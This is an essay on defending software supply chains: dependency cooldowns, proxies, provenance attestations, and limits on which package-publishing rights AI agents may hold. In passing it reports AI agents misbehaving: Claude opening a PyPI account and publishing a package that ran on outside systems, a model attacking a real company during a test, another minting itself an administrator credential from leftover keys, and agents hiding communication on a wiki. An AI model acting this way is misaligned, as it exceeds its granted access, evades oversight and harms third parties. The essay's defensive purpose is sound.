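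Lockfiles stop protecting a project when somebody refreshes them. A cooldown, a consumer's rule not to install a release until it has been public for a set time, protects the project during a refresh. Semgrep's *Feeling the heat from Malicious Packages?* (2026) gives the example of a project that uses a five-week-old version of LiteLLM when two newer versions are available, a safe one from three weeks ago and a malicious one from yesterday. A refresh picks the malicious version unless the project has a one-week cooldown, in which case it picks the safe one.

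Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Manager Trends*, found that more packaging tools added cooldowns than any other new feature between May and September 2026. But most tools leave them off until the user sets them. PyPI advises users of pip and uv, another Python installer, to set their own waiting period. Gooding (2026), in *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo*, reports that Rust's package manager will also leave the choice to users.

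A few tools now protect users by default:

| Tool | Default protection | Date |
|---|---|---|
| pnpm 10 | Blocks dependencies' install scripts | 7 January 2025 |
| pnpm 11 | One-day cooldown | 28 April 2026 |
| npm 12 | Blocks dependencies' install scripts | 8 July 2026 |
| Dependabot, GitHub's update bot | Three-day cooldown before it proposes a routine update | 14 July 2026 |
| Composer 2.10, for PHP | Filters out packages on a malware list | By early September 2026 |

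By default, pnpm 11 can still install package versions that are less than 24 hours old. According to *npm pnpm 11.1.3*, a copy of that version's release notes, if pnpm picks a version that is too new, it adds the version to a list of exceptions and lets the install go ahead, unless the user has turned on a strict mode. Robert, who took the pnpm and npm dates from the npm registry, writes that pnpm 11 installs nothing less than 24 hours old, which overstates the default protection.

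Consumers can also bypass a cooldown by accident. Paterson notes in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that a project's settings don't cover a `pip install` run outside the project. Nesbitt mentions an attack in which an old version of pnpm ignored the cooldown setting. npm 12 and pnpm 12 now stop with an error if they don't recognise a setting.

An internal mirror or proxy avoids these gaps because it applies one rule to every machine that has to install through it. Jurković (2026), in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, describes a proxy that blocks new npm and PyPI releases for seven days. It refused 71 downloads in its first twelve days, and the ones Jurković checked were all normal releases. We can judge some of the inconvenience from this, but not how many attacks the proxy will stop.

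A proxy is particularly useful for enforcing the cooldown on coding agents. Semgrep lets its developers add their own exceptions to the cooldown, which is reasonable for people who know why they need a new version. An agent may add an exception just to get a failed install to work. It can't if the cooldown is enforced by a proxy it has no permission to change.

Some companies also keep a list of approved packages. Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian recommends this in IT Brew's *Developer tips*, together with a wait of 24 to 72 hours for new versions. The wait matters because approval happens once per package, so a company with only a list that had approved axios years ago would have let the malicious version through. Approving each version separately is safer, but somebody has to do it for hundreds of dependencies.

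### How many attacks would a cooldown have avoided?

The most widely cited figure comes from William Woodruff, who argued for cooldowns in November 2025. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined lasted less than a week. By the same count, a 14-day cooldown would have prevented all but one. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 incidents between 2018 and 2026 to justify Dependabot's three-day cooldown. It concludes that a cooldown could have filtered out most of the short-lived releases, but doesn't give a number.

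Even shorter waits would have been enough in many of the 2026 cases. Datadog calculates that a 12-hour wait would have stopped the malicious axios releases from spreading. Six of the eight cases in the table of response times were over within a day.

These counts include only attacks that somebody discovered, usually because they were noisy. They also leave out attacks to which a cooldown wouldn't apply. When attackers moved the tags of Trivy's build step and of changed-files, consumers who had chosen old versions got new code. A rule that checks only a version's original release date would have let that code through.

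insanitybit (2025), in *On dependency cooldowns*, raises a more basic objection: past attacks can't tell us how long malware would stay hidden if everybody had a cooldown. Attackers could write code that does nothing for the first two weeks. Datadog expects patient attackers to try this. A cooldown would still give scanners more time to examine the code, but they would have to recognise it without seeing it do any harm.

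### Does somebody else have to install first?

Paterson objects that people who use cooldowns are free-riding, since they are safe only because others install new releases immediately, get hacked and raise the alarm. If everyone waited a week, they would all install the bad release on day eight.

Replying in carlana's forum thread *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Woodruff accepts that cooldowns are a form of free-riding, but says developers who use them free-ride on security companies that are paid to find malware quickly. Those companies scan new releases whether or not any developer installs them. Woodruff says they found the LiteLLM malware, for example, although PyPI credits 13 reports from "concerned users", some of whom may have been victims.

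Claude's package is clearer evidence for Woodruff's reply, because PyPI removed it quickly even though apparently only security vendors had installed it. Scanners can therefore catch a malicious package without developers installing it first. But a cooldown wouldn't have protected the vendor that Claude broke into, because scanners have to examine new packages.

The reply works less well for releases that are harmful by mistake. Suppose an agent publishes a version of a date library that miscalculates leap years. Paterson's objection still applies to mistakes like this, because there is no malicious code for a malware scanner to detect and the first person to find the error will probably be a user.

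Paterson would make the registry hold every release for a few days before distributing it, as Debian makes packages wait 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing version. During that time, scanners could examine the release, and the registry could notify the maintainers, who would then know if somebody else had published it. The delay would also protect people who have never heard of cooldowns. npm's five-minute scan is a version of this, but it is too short for a maintainer to react.

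### When the new release is a security fix

A cooldown also delays good releases, including some that fix flaws attackers are already exploiting. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) cites earlier research that linked outdated dependencies to higher security risk.

The usual solution is to let security updates skip the cooldown. Dependabot proposes them immediately, and Nesbitt reports that Dependabot, Renovate (another update bot) and Hex (the package manager for Elixir and Erlang) can all lift the cooldown once someone publishes a security advisory about the version it is keeping users on. Relying on an advisory is safer than trusting a publisher who calls a release urgent, because an attacker would do the same.

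The exemption depends on when the advisory appears. Suppose a maintainer releases a fix on Monday, the advisory comes out on Thursday and a company has a seven-day cooldown. The company gets the fix on Thursday instead of the following Monday, but for three days attackers can compare the old and new code and work out what the flaw was. If nobody publishes an advisory, the company waits the full week unless a developer overrides the rule. A one-day cooldown would have given the company the fix on Tuesday and still outlasted most of the attacks in the table.

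Cooldowns can also make builds fail. Classmethod's *pnpm v11 minimumReleaseAge Causes Dependabot CI Failures* describes builds that failed because of `caniuse-lite`, an indirect dependency that has a new version almost every day. Developers who see such failures every week may be tempted to turn the cooldown off.

### Limiting what the code can do

If a bad release gets through, the consumer can still limit the permissions it runs with. Blocking install scripts prevents it from running during installation, which helps against worms such as ChainDrop. npm 12 had been out for less than four weeks when ChainDrop appeared, so many machines were presumably still using older versions. Blocking install scripts would not have stopped the agent-framework malware, which didn't need one and ran the next time Python started.

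Eric Paulsen of Coder also recommends deleting build environments after each job, making credentials expire within an hour, and blocking outgoing connections to any address not on an approved list. Malware would then have little to steal and nowhere to send it.

Each of these defenses has a gap. The TanStack attackers needed only a short-lived credential and six minutes. A list of approved destinations usually has to include the package registry and often GitHub, and attackers have used both to store stolen or collected data. Tools for controlling outgoing traffic are also incomplete. In July, GitHub described a firewall for its build service that so far only recorded connections, with blocking planned for later. Those records can help a company work out what it lost, but only after the data has gone.

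Limits on what a build can access work when other measures fail, because they don't depend on anyone recognising the release as bad. For example, a build that can't reach the billing database can't damage it, whether the code came from a criminal or from an AI agent that made a mistake.

### What a provenance attestation proves

A provenance attestation is a signed record of which source and build process produced a release. According to PyPI's *Security model and considerations*, the basic kind asserts that an authorised publisher, such as a particular build service working from a particular repository, published the package. It also lets consumers detect whether anyone altered the file afterwards, for example on a mirror.

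An attestation blocks a bad release only if the consumer checks it and refuses releases that come from anywhere other than the expected source. With such a rule, a company would reject an impostor's package in a dependency confusion attack, or a release that somebody uploaded from a laptop with a stolen token. Requiring only that a release have some valid attestation is much weaker, since an attacker can build a malicious package in their own repository and get a truthful attestation for it.

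The TanStack attacker was inside the project's own pipeline, so the 84 malicious releases had valid attestations that named the correct repository and workflow. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from the project behind the widely used build security standard SLSA, explains that npm's attestations meet the standard's Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and a signed record. Level 3 also requires isolation, so that one build can't plant files in another's cache or reach the signing credentials. SLSA says a Level 3 system would have prevented this attack.

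Isolation doesn't help if the harmful code is in the project's own source. Suppose an agent maintains a company's date library and can merge its own changes and start the release workflow. Users complain about error messages, so the agent makes the library replace any invalid date with today's date. The tests pass and the workflow publishes the new version. The billing team's installer accepts it because the attestation lists the expected repository, workflow and commit, and the team starts sending invoices with the wrong dates.

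Every statement in that attestation is true. A Level 3 build would have produced the same package, and so would an independent rebuild from source to check for tampering. The attestation proves where the release came from, but not that the change was a good idea, that its author meant well or that a person decided to publish it.

SLSA has separate records for source code, which can show whether a project required review and which accounts took part. A billing team could require those too, but they don't show whether an agent was using one of the accounts. The ordinary attestation is more useful after a bad release has caused damage, because it identifies the commit that changed the dates.

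## Which publication rights agents should never hold

Since an attestation can't show that a person decided to publish, a project that wants a person to decide has to limit what its agents can publish by themselves. The case for a strict limit has five premises:

1. Publishing runs code with other people's authority.
2. The publisher can't control who fetches a release.
3. Nobody can fully recall a release.
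4. An agent can misjudge its situation, and other people can misdirect it.
5. A separate check costs little compared with the harm it could prevent.

No agent should hold the final, unreviewed right to publish to a registry or repository that outsiders use. The right is final if a release becomes available with no further step, and unreviewed if nobody except the agent has to approve it. An outsider is anyone who hasn't knowingly agreed to run the agent's unreviewed work, which can include another team in the same company.

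The argument also depends on the moral assumption that people shouldn't expose strangers to a risk of lasting harm when an easy check would reduce it. Few people would dispute this, so most of the disagreement is about the other premises.

### Do consumers accept the risk when they install?

Installers now give published code fewer chances to run. Besides blocking install scripts, GitHub made npm 12 refuse dependencies from Git repositories and arbitrary web addresses unless the user allows them. But a library's code still runs when a program uses it.

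A developer who writes a version range is relying on the maintainers' judgement, and may not know that an agent now decides what to release. This weakens the objection that consumers accept the risk, even though the developer agreed in advance to run whatever the maintainers release and open-source licences usually disclaim responsibility for the result.

Maintainers can fix this by saying so and publishing the agent's unreviewed versions under a separate package name. People who install that package have agreed to the risk, so the conclusion doesn't apply to them. Labelling some versions of the main package as experimental isn't enough, because a credential for publishing test versions may also work for ordinary ones, as it did at Cline. Installing another library that depends on the experimental package doesn't count as consent either, because that library's users may never have heard of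 the agent.

### Can a publisher limit the audience?

A publisher can limit the audience by using a private registry, and the conclusion doesn't apply to a registry that only the agent's own environment can reach. npm also offers restricted packages, but only under a user's or organisation's prefix. According to npm, a new package is public unless the publisher specifies otherwise, so forgetting to set that option could expose an internal package to everyone.

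Most public packages have few users, which lowers the expected harm. But Claude's package had no legitimate users and still ran on 15 systems. A package can also gain users later if somebody adds it to a popular project without telling the publisher.

### Is a quick correction good enough?

Registries remove many bad releases within hours, and an agent could publish a correction in minutes. For ordinary bugs, this is a strong argument for automated release. If an agent breaks a text-colouring library and fixes it five minutes later, the mistake harms hardly anyone.

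Removing or correcting the code doesn't undo what it has already done, such as stealing a key or sending a wrong invoice. The premise is therefore strongest for theft and for errors that nobody notices quickly. But an agent can't reliably tell in advance which kind of mistake its next release contains.

Six cyber security agencies from five countries treat irreversibility as a reason to involve a person. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), they advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require human approval before any high-impact action. They list sending data out of a network among the actions that may need a human checkpoint. They have no specific rule on publishing packages, so applying their advice to releases is an inference, but a small one, because every upload to a public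 registry sends data out of the network.

### Would a more capable agent need the check?

Claude explained away good evidence that PyPI was real. The premise about misjudgement is, if anything, too narrow, because an agent can also behave badly when it correctly believes a system is real. In another of Anthropic's incidents, a fictional company in a test shared its name with a real website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs. In all four, it eventually recognised that the system was real, but this never made it stop. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

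People can also misdirect an agent that fully understands its situation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs security patches. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow both. Someone could similarly ask an agent that releases packages to publish a fix and add a new co-owner.

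Models are improving. The most recent Anthropic model involved in those incidents stopped attacking once it concluded its target was real, and Anthropic believes the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour in all three incidents. Later models also did much better in the Siren tests. A project might reasonably trust such a model with more than it would have trusted Mythos 5, but a better model doesn't help if an attacker steals the agent's credential.

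People misuse the same rights. They lose tokens, approve changes they haven't read and rush out broken releases, and most of the worms in 2025 and 2026 started from human accounts. An agent may already be more careful than a maintainer working late. These are good reasons to check human releases too, at least for popular packages.

Many packages have only one maintainer, so there may be no second person to check a release. This is a weaker argument for leaving agents unchecked, because an agent normally has somebody responsible for it who can do the checking. Agents' mistakes are also more likely to repeat, because thousands of projects may use the same model, and wording that misdirects it in one project has a fair chance of working in the others.

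### What a check costs, and what a tired reviewer can catch

The premise about effort is the easiest to dispute, because a check takes time to set up and somebody has to do it for every release. According to the developer blog philna.sh (2026), npm's trusted publishing needs separate settings for each package, which is fine for a few packages but a huge hassle for many.

Suppose a reviewer who costs $90 an hour spends ten minutes on each release an agent prepares, which comes to $15 a release. Suppose also that one release in 2,000 would seriously harm outsiders, and the reviewer would catch half of those. Reviewing 4,000 releases would then cost $60,000 and stop one harmful release on average, so the review is worth its cost if such a release does more than $60,000 of damage on average.

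| What the reviewer does | Cost per release | Bad releases caught | Harm at which the check pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the changes for ten minutes | $15 | 50% | $60,000 |
| Spends ten minutes but is too tired to concentrate | $15 | 5% | $600,000 |
| Approves after ten seconds | $0.25 | 1% | $50,000 |

These figures are all invented, but they show where the premise is weak. A bad release of a hobby library with ten users would rarely do $50,000 of harm, but one cloud key stolen from a user of a popular library could. For the hobby library, a careful review of every release is hard to justify on cost alone, but a ten-second approval would take its maintainer about half an hour a year.

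A maintainer who skips the review saves $15, while the risk usually falls on strangers. Maintainers who weigh only their own interests will therefore tend to check too little.

Tired reviewers are a serious problem. npm lets a maintainer approve up to 100 package versions with a single two-factor check, although it asks the maintainer to look at every name first. According to OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of software security risks, agents' polished explanations have already misled people into approving harmful actions. A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary won't notice if the package contains something else. Slides on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, list the scaling of human oversight among the new risks from agents.

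A reviewer can notice an unplanned release without reading the code. If Cline had accepted only staged releases, which wait for a maintainer's approval, the person with the stolen token could have uploaded version 2.3.0 but not made it public. Under the same rule, the 84 malicious TanStack versions would have waited for approval, and their number alone should have alarmed a maintainer. npm made staged releases generally available 11 days after the TanStack attack.

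An unexpected release is much easier to spot than a bad line in an expected one, such as the change to invalid dates in the date library. To catch bad lines, a second agent could read every line of the release and report to the reviewer. The agencies recommend approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by several agents plus a person for high-stakes ones. The second agent should inspect the package itself rather than rely on the publishing agent's description. Two agents built on the same model may still miss the same problem.

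### Urgent fixes and the case for automated release

Separate approval can delay a security fix. If an agent repairs a flaw at 2 a.m. and the only maintainer wakes at 7 a.m., attackers have five more hours to exploit it. A large project can have someone on call, but a small one often can't, and in some cases the delay will do more harm than the approval prevents.

Letting an agent publish urgent releases without a maintainer's approval would be risky, because anyone who misdirected the agent or stole its credential could claim urgency. A safer way to shorten the delay is for the agent to build, test and stage the fix immediately, then alert the maintainer, who only has to inspect and approve it.

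Those who favour automated release also argue, with good reason, that a person has often made the decision already. In many projects, a maintainer reviews and merges a change, and a workflow then publishes it without further approval. If the workflow publishes exactly what the maintainer merged, a second approval adds less, and an agent can reasonably start the release as long as it can't alter the source, the build or the version between the merge and the release. The TanStack attackers exploited that gap by getting their code into the pipeline, so approval at the merge wouldn't have stopped them.

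Separate approval therefore means that someone other than the agent accepts the specific release, and that the agent can't change or fake that decision. Approval can happen when the code is merged or at the registry. Approval at the registry protects against more attacks because it covers the finished package.

### Which rights let an agent obtain others

Some rights are more dangerous than the right to publish a single release because an agent can use them to gain further rights that may outlast its original credential. For example, a co-owner added by the agent can keep publishing after the agent's token is revoked.

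In July 2026, GitHub announced that it would stop npm tokens that skip two-factor authentication from creating or deleting tokens and from changing a package's maintainers, access or trusted publishing settings. It expected the change to take effect in early August. The rule doesn't mention agents, but it applies to any agent that uses such a token.

Axios reports that, in OpenAI's tests, a model found signing keys left behind by earlier agents and used them to make itself a new administrator credential. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. They also say that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. Letting an agent edit the approval rule for its own releases goes against both recommendations.

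An agent shouldn't be able to approve its own release either. npm doesn't accept a workflow's short-lived credentials for approvals, which require an interactive login and a second factor. This protection works only if the agent can't use the second factor. An agent that controls a developer's logged-in browser and can read their one-time codes might be able to approve the release, so a physical security key is a better choice.

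Permission to move tags needs separate treatment. On npm, someone who doesn't specify a version gets the one tagged `latest`, so an agent that can move this tag could send new users back to an old version with a known flaw. npm makes tag management a separate permission for trusted workflows and leaves it off by default. It describes one permission for all of a package's tags, so a workflow that may move `next`, a common tag for previews, can presumably move `latest` too.

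Claiming a new public name can be risky even when the package is empty, because the name may already appear in other people's instructions, as `react-codeshift` did, or belong to a company's private package. Staging doesn't fully prevent an agent from claiming a name. According to npm's guide to staged publishing, staging a package that doesn't exist yet creates a public placeholder under that name before anyone approves the contents. But according to npm's manual for the staging command, the package must already exist, so a project should check which is true before relying on staging.

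No registry enforces an approval step for instructions that agents write for other agents. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks about the wiki its agents had used as a message board. The wiki's operators couldn't have been expected to guard against that use, but teams can do more to protect their own instruction files. The agencies recommend cryptographically signing authorised commands and instructions so that an agent can reject text from an unapproved source. Somebody still has to review the instructions, because a signature doesn't show that they are sensible.

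### A verdict on each right

npm's rules cover publishing but treat an agent like any other automated publisher. The agencies' guidance covers agents but has no rule specific to packages. Most verdicts in the table combine the two, and the last column marks where they are inferences. "Never" means that a person has to do it, even if the agent suggests it.

| Right | Verdict | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
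| Open an account on a public registry | Never | The account has publication rights that nobody granted and perhaps nobody knows about | Inference from the PyPI and RubyGems cases |
| Claim a new public name | Only with separate approval | Other people's installers or instructions may already use the name | Inference from slopsquatting and dependency confusion |
| Release a new version to outsiders | Only with separate approval | The code runs with their authority and nobody can fully recall it | npm recommends approval for all automated releases; requiring it for agents is an inference |
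| Move a tag that outsiders follow | Only with separate approval | Consumers can get different code without any new upload | npm turns the permission off by default; the verdict is an inference |
| Add an owner | Never | The new owner can keep publishing after the agent loses its access | Inference from GitHub's limits on tokens |
| Create a publishing token | Never | The agent could extend its own access | The Australian Signals Directorate's rule on privileges; applying it to tokens is an inference |
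| Change the release workflow | Only with separate approval | Whoever controls a trusted workflow can publish through it | Inference from how trusted publishing works |
| Change the approval rule | Never | The agent could remove the check on itself | The Australian Signals Directorate's rule on who decides when approval is necessary |
| Approve its own release | Never | There would be no separate check | npm rejects workflow credentials for approvals; extending this to every registry is an inference |
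| Edit instructions that other people's agents obey | Only with separate approval | Those agents act on the edit with their own access | Inference from the Australian Signals Directorate's advice on signed instructions |
| Stage a new version of an existing package | Acceptable | Nobody can install it until a person approves it | npm's design; the verdict is an inference |
| Release under a separate name to people who have agreed | Acceptable | The consumers know that nobody reviewed it | Inference |
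| Publish to a throwaway private registry | Acceptable | Only the agent's own environment can fetch the package | Inference |

The verdict against letting agents publish new versions alone is the least certain. A team with a tiny library, good tests and a capable agent might never regret allowing it, and the library's users would get fixes sooner. The verdict still applies to that library because the team can't tell when somebody will add it to something important. It could change if an agent caused less harm over many real releases than a human reviewer prevents. The verdicts on tokens, owners and approval rules should hold even then, since an agent rarely needs control over them to release software.

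### Throwaway registries and read-only proxies

An agent often needs to publish a package only to test whether it installs properly, and a temporary private registry is enough for that. The team starts a registry inside the test environment, the agent uploads its package and installs it from there, and the team deletes the registry and the package when the test ends. The registry must not forward uploads to a public one, and no other team's installer should use it, because either could spread the package beyond the test.

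An agent can install other people's packages through a proxy that only allows downloads. npm similarly recommends read-only tokens for workflows that install private packages. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents reached the internet through a package proxy, so the proxy needs to be isolated and patched promptly, like any other server exposed to agents.

According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, OWASP recommends a broader form of this approach, called "least agency", alongside the older rule of least privilege, with approval for individual actions and controls on outgoing traffic. Least privilege limits what an agent can access, and least agency also limits how much it may do without asking. For example, an agent that writes release notes doesn't need the authority to decide when to release.

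### Staged releases that a person completes

GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) introduced a queue between the upload and the public release. With an agent, it can work like this:

1. The agent prepares a change, and a workflow builds and tests the package.
2. The workflow uploads the finished package to npm's queue, where consumers can't install it.
3. A maintainer downloads the package from the queue and inspects it.
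4. The maintainer approves it with a second factor, and npm makes it public.

Only the final step of publishing needs a person. Uploading to the queue needs no second factor and works with any type of token, so automated pipelines can carry on as before, as InfoQ's *npm Staged Publishing Available* (2026) notes.

If a project still allows direct publishing, an agent whose upload is waiting for approval could bypass the queue by publishing the next version directly. npm warns that staging alone doesn't make an account more secure, because direct publishing still works. It advises maintainers to delete tokens that skip two-factor authentication, set packages to reject publishing with tokens, and give trusted workflows permission only to stage.

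Defaults have improved, but mostly for new projects. Trusted workflows set up before 20 May 2026 kept the right to publish directly. Those set up since 3 September can always stage, and the owner chooses whether they can also publish directly. A package can have up to ten trusted workflows, each with its own permissions, so the owner has to check them all.

PyPI can't do the same yet. Its equivalent, staged previews, still depends on a proposed standard called PEP 694, according to PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026). Until staged previews are available, Python projects need to put the approval step in the build service.

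### Trusted publishing through a protected workflow

According to npm, trusted publishing follows a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), and PyPI and RubyGems offer it too. With trusted publishing, an agent needs no token, but it can still publish if it controls the workflow.

An agent can control publication indirectly. npm's example GitHub workflow publishes whenever somebody adds a tag beginning with "v" to the repository, so an agent allowed to create such a tag can start a release without editing the workflow file. npm recommends limiting who can create release tags and using deployment environments, a GitHub feature that can pause a job until someone approves it. Projects that publish to PyPI can use the same feature.

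A protected environment differs from npm's queue in what the approver sees. GitHub pauses the job before it finishes, so the approver may be judging the source before the final package exists. If somebody has planted files in a shared cache, the package could still differ from what the approver expected. npm's example turns off package caching in release builds, which blocks one way of doing this.

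A safe setup for an agent therefore needs several separate protections. The agent may propose code changes, but a person merges them. Only a maintainer can change the workflow file, create a release tag or approve the environment. The workflow may only stage a release. Together, these settings meet the requirements in the table, and an agent that gets around one of them still can't publish.

### Short-lived credentials for one package

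When a registry or older build system can't use trusted publishing, a person can give the agent's workflow a credential for one package just before an approved release and revoke it afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend such just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions, with access limited to the resources, operations and time that the task needs.

Limiting each credential to one package also slows a worm. In the earlier example, each credential covered three packages and each bad release led to 24 more. With one package per credential, that number falls to 8 (200 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 1). This is still enough for rapid spread, so the limit works best with approval.

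Short credential lifetimes help mainly when a credential leaks and nobody notices. After the Shai-Hulud attack on npm, PyPI found some PyPI publishing credentials exposed in compromised repositories. It revoked them and found no evidence that anyone had used them. If the credentials had expired within minutes, PyPI would not have needed to revoke them. But a short lifetime does little to stop an agent that already holds the credential, because an upload takes seconds.

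Agents also shouldn't keep publishing permissions that their owners have forgotten. npm now cancels a new trusted publishing configuration if the workflow doesn't complete its first release within two days. It doesn't cancel older configurations that have worked before, so owners still have to review those.

### Why the network matters as much as the token

None of these credential limits stops an agent from opening its own account on a public registry, as Claude did on PyPI.

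Registries can make sign-up harder. RubyGems tightened its limits on new accounts, and PyPI now checks the reputation of email addresses and rejects those it identifies as disposable. Both measures should reduce mass sign-ups. But a registry open to anyone can't reliably tell which sign-ups come from agents, so the people who run the agent have to enforce the rule.

Blocking requests that send data to registries, and letting the agent install only through a read-only proxy, can prevent it from publishing packages. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI decided to restrict network access in its tests and alert staff to problems within 30 minutes, according to CyberScoop. An alert that fast could have cut short the two-day flood of packages on RubyGems, but it would have been too slow to prevent the first infection in the axios attack.

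Some agents need the open web, and blocking individual registries won't cover every place they could publish. The team can give browsing and package building to separate agents, so the one with internet access has no code to release and the one building packages can't reach a public registry. If one agent has to do both, the team can't guarantee that it has no publication rights.
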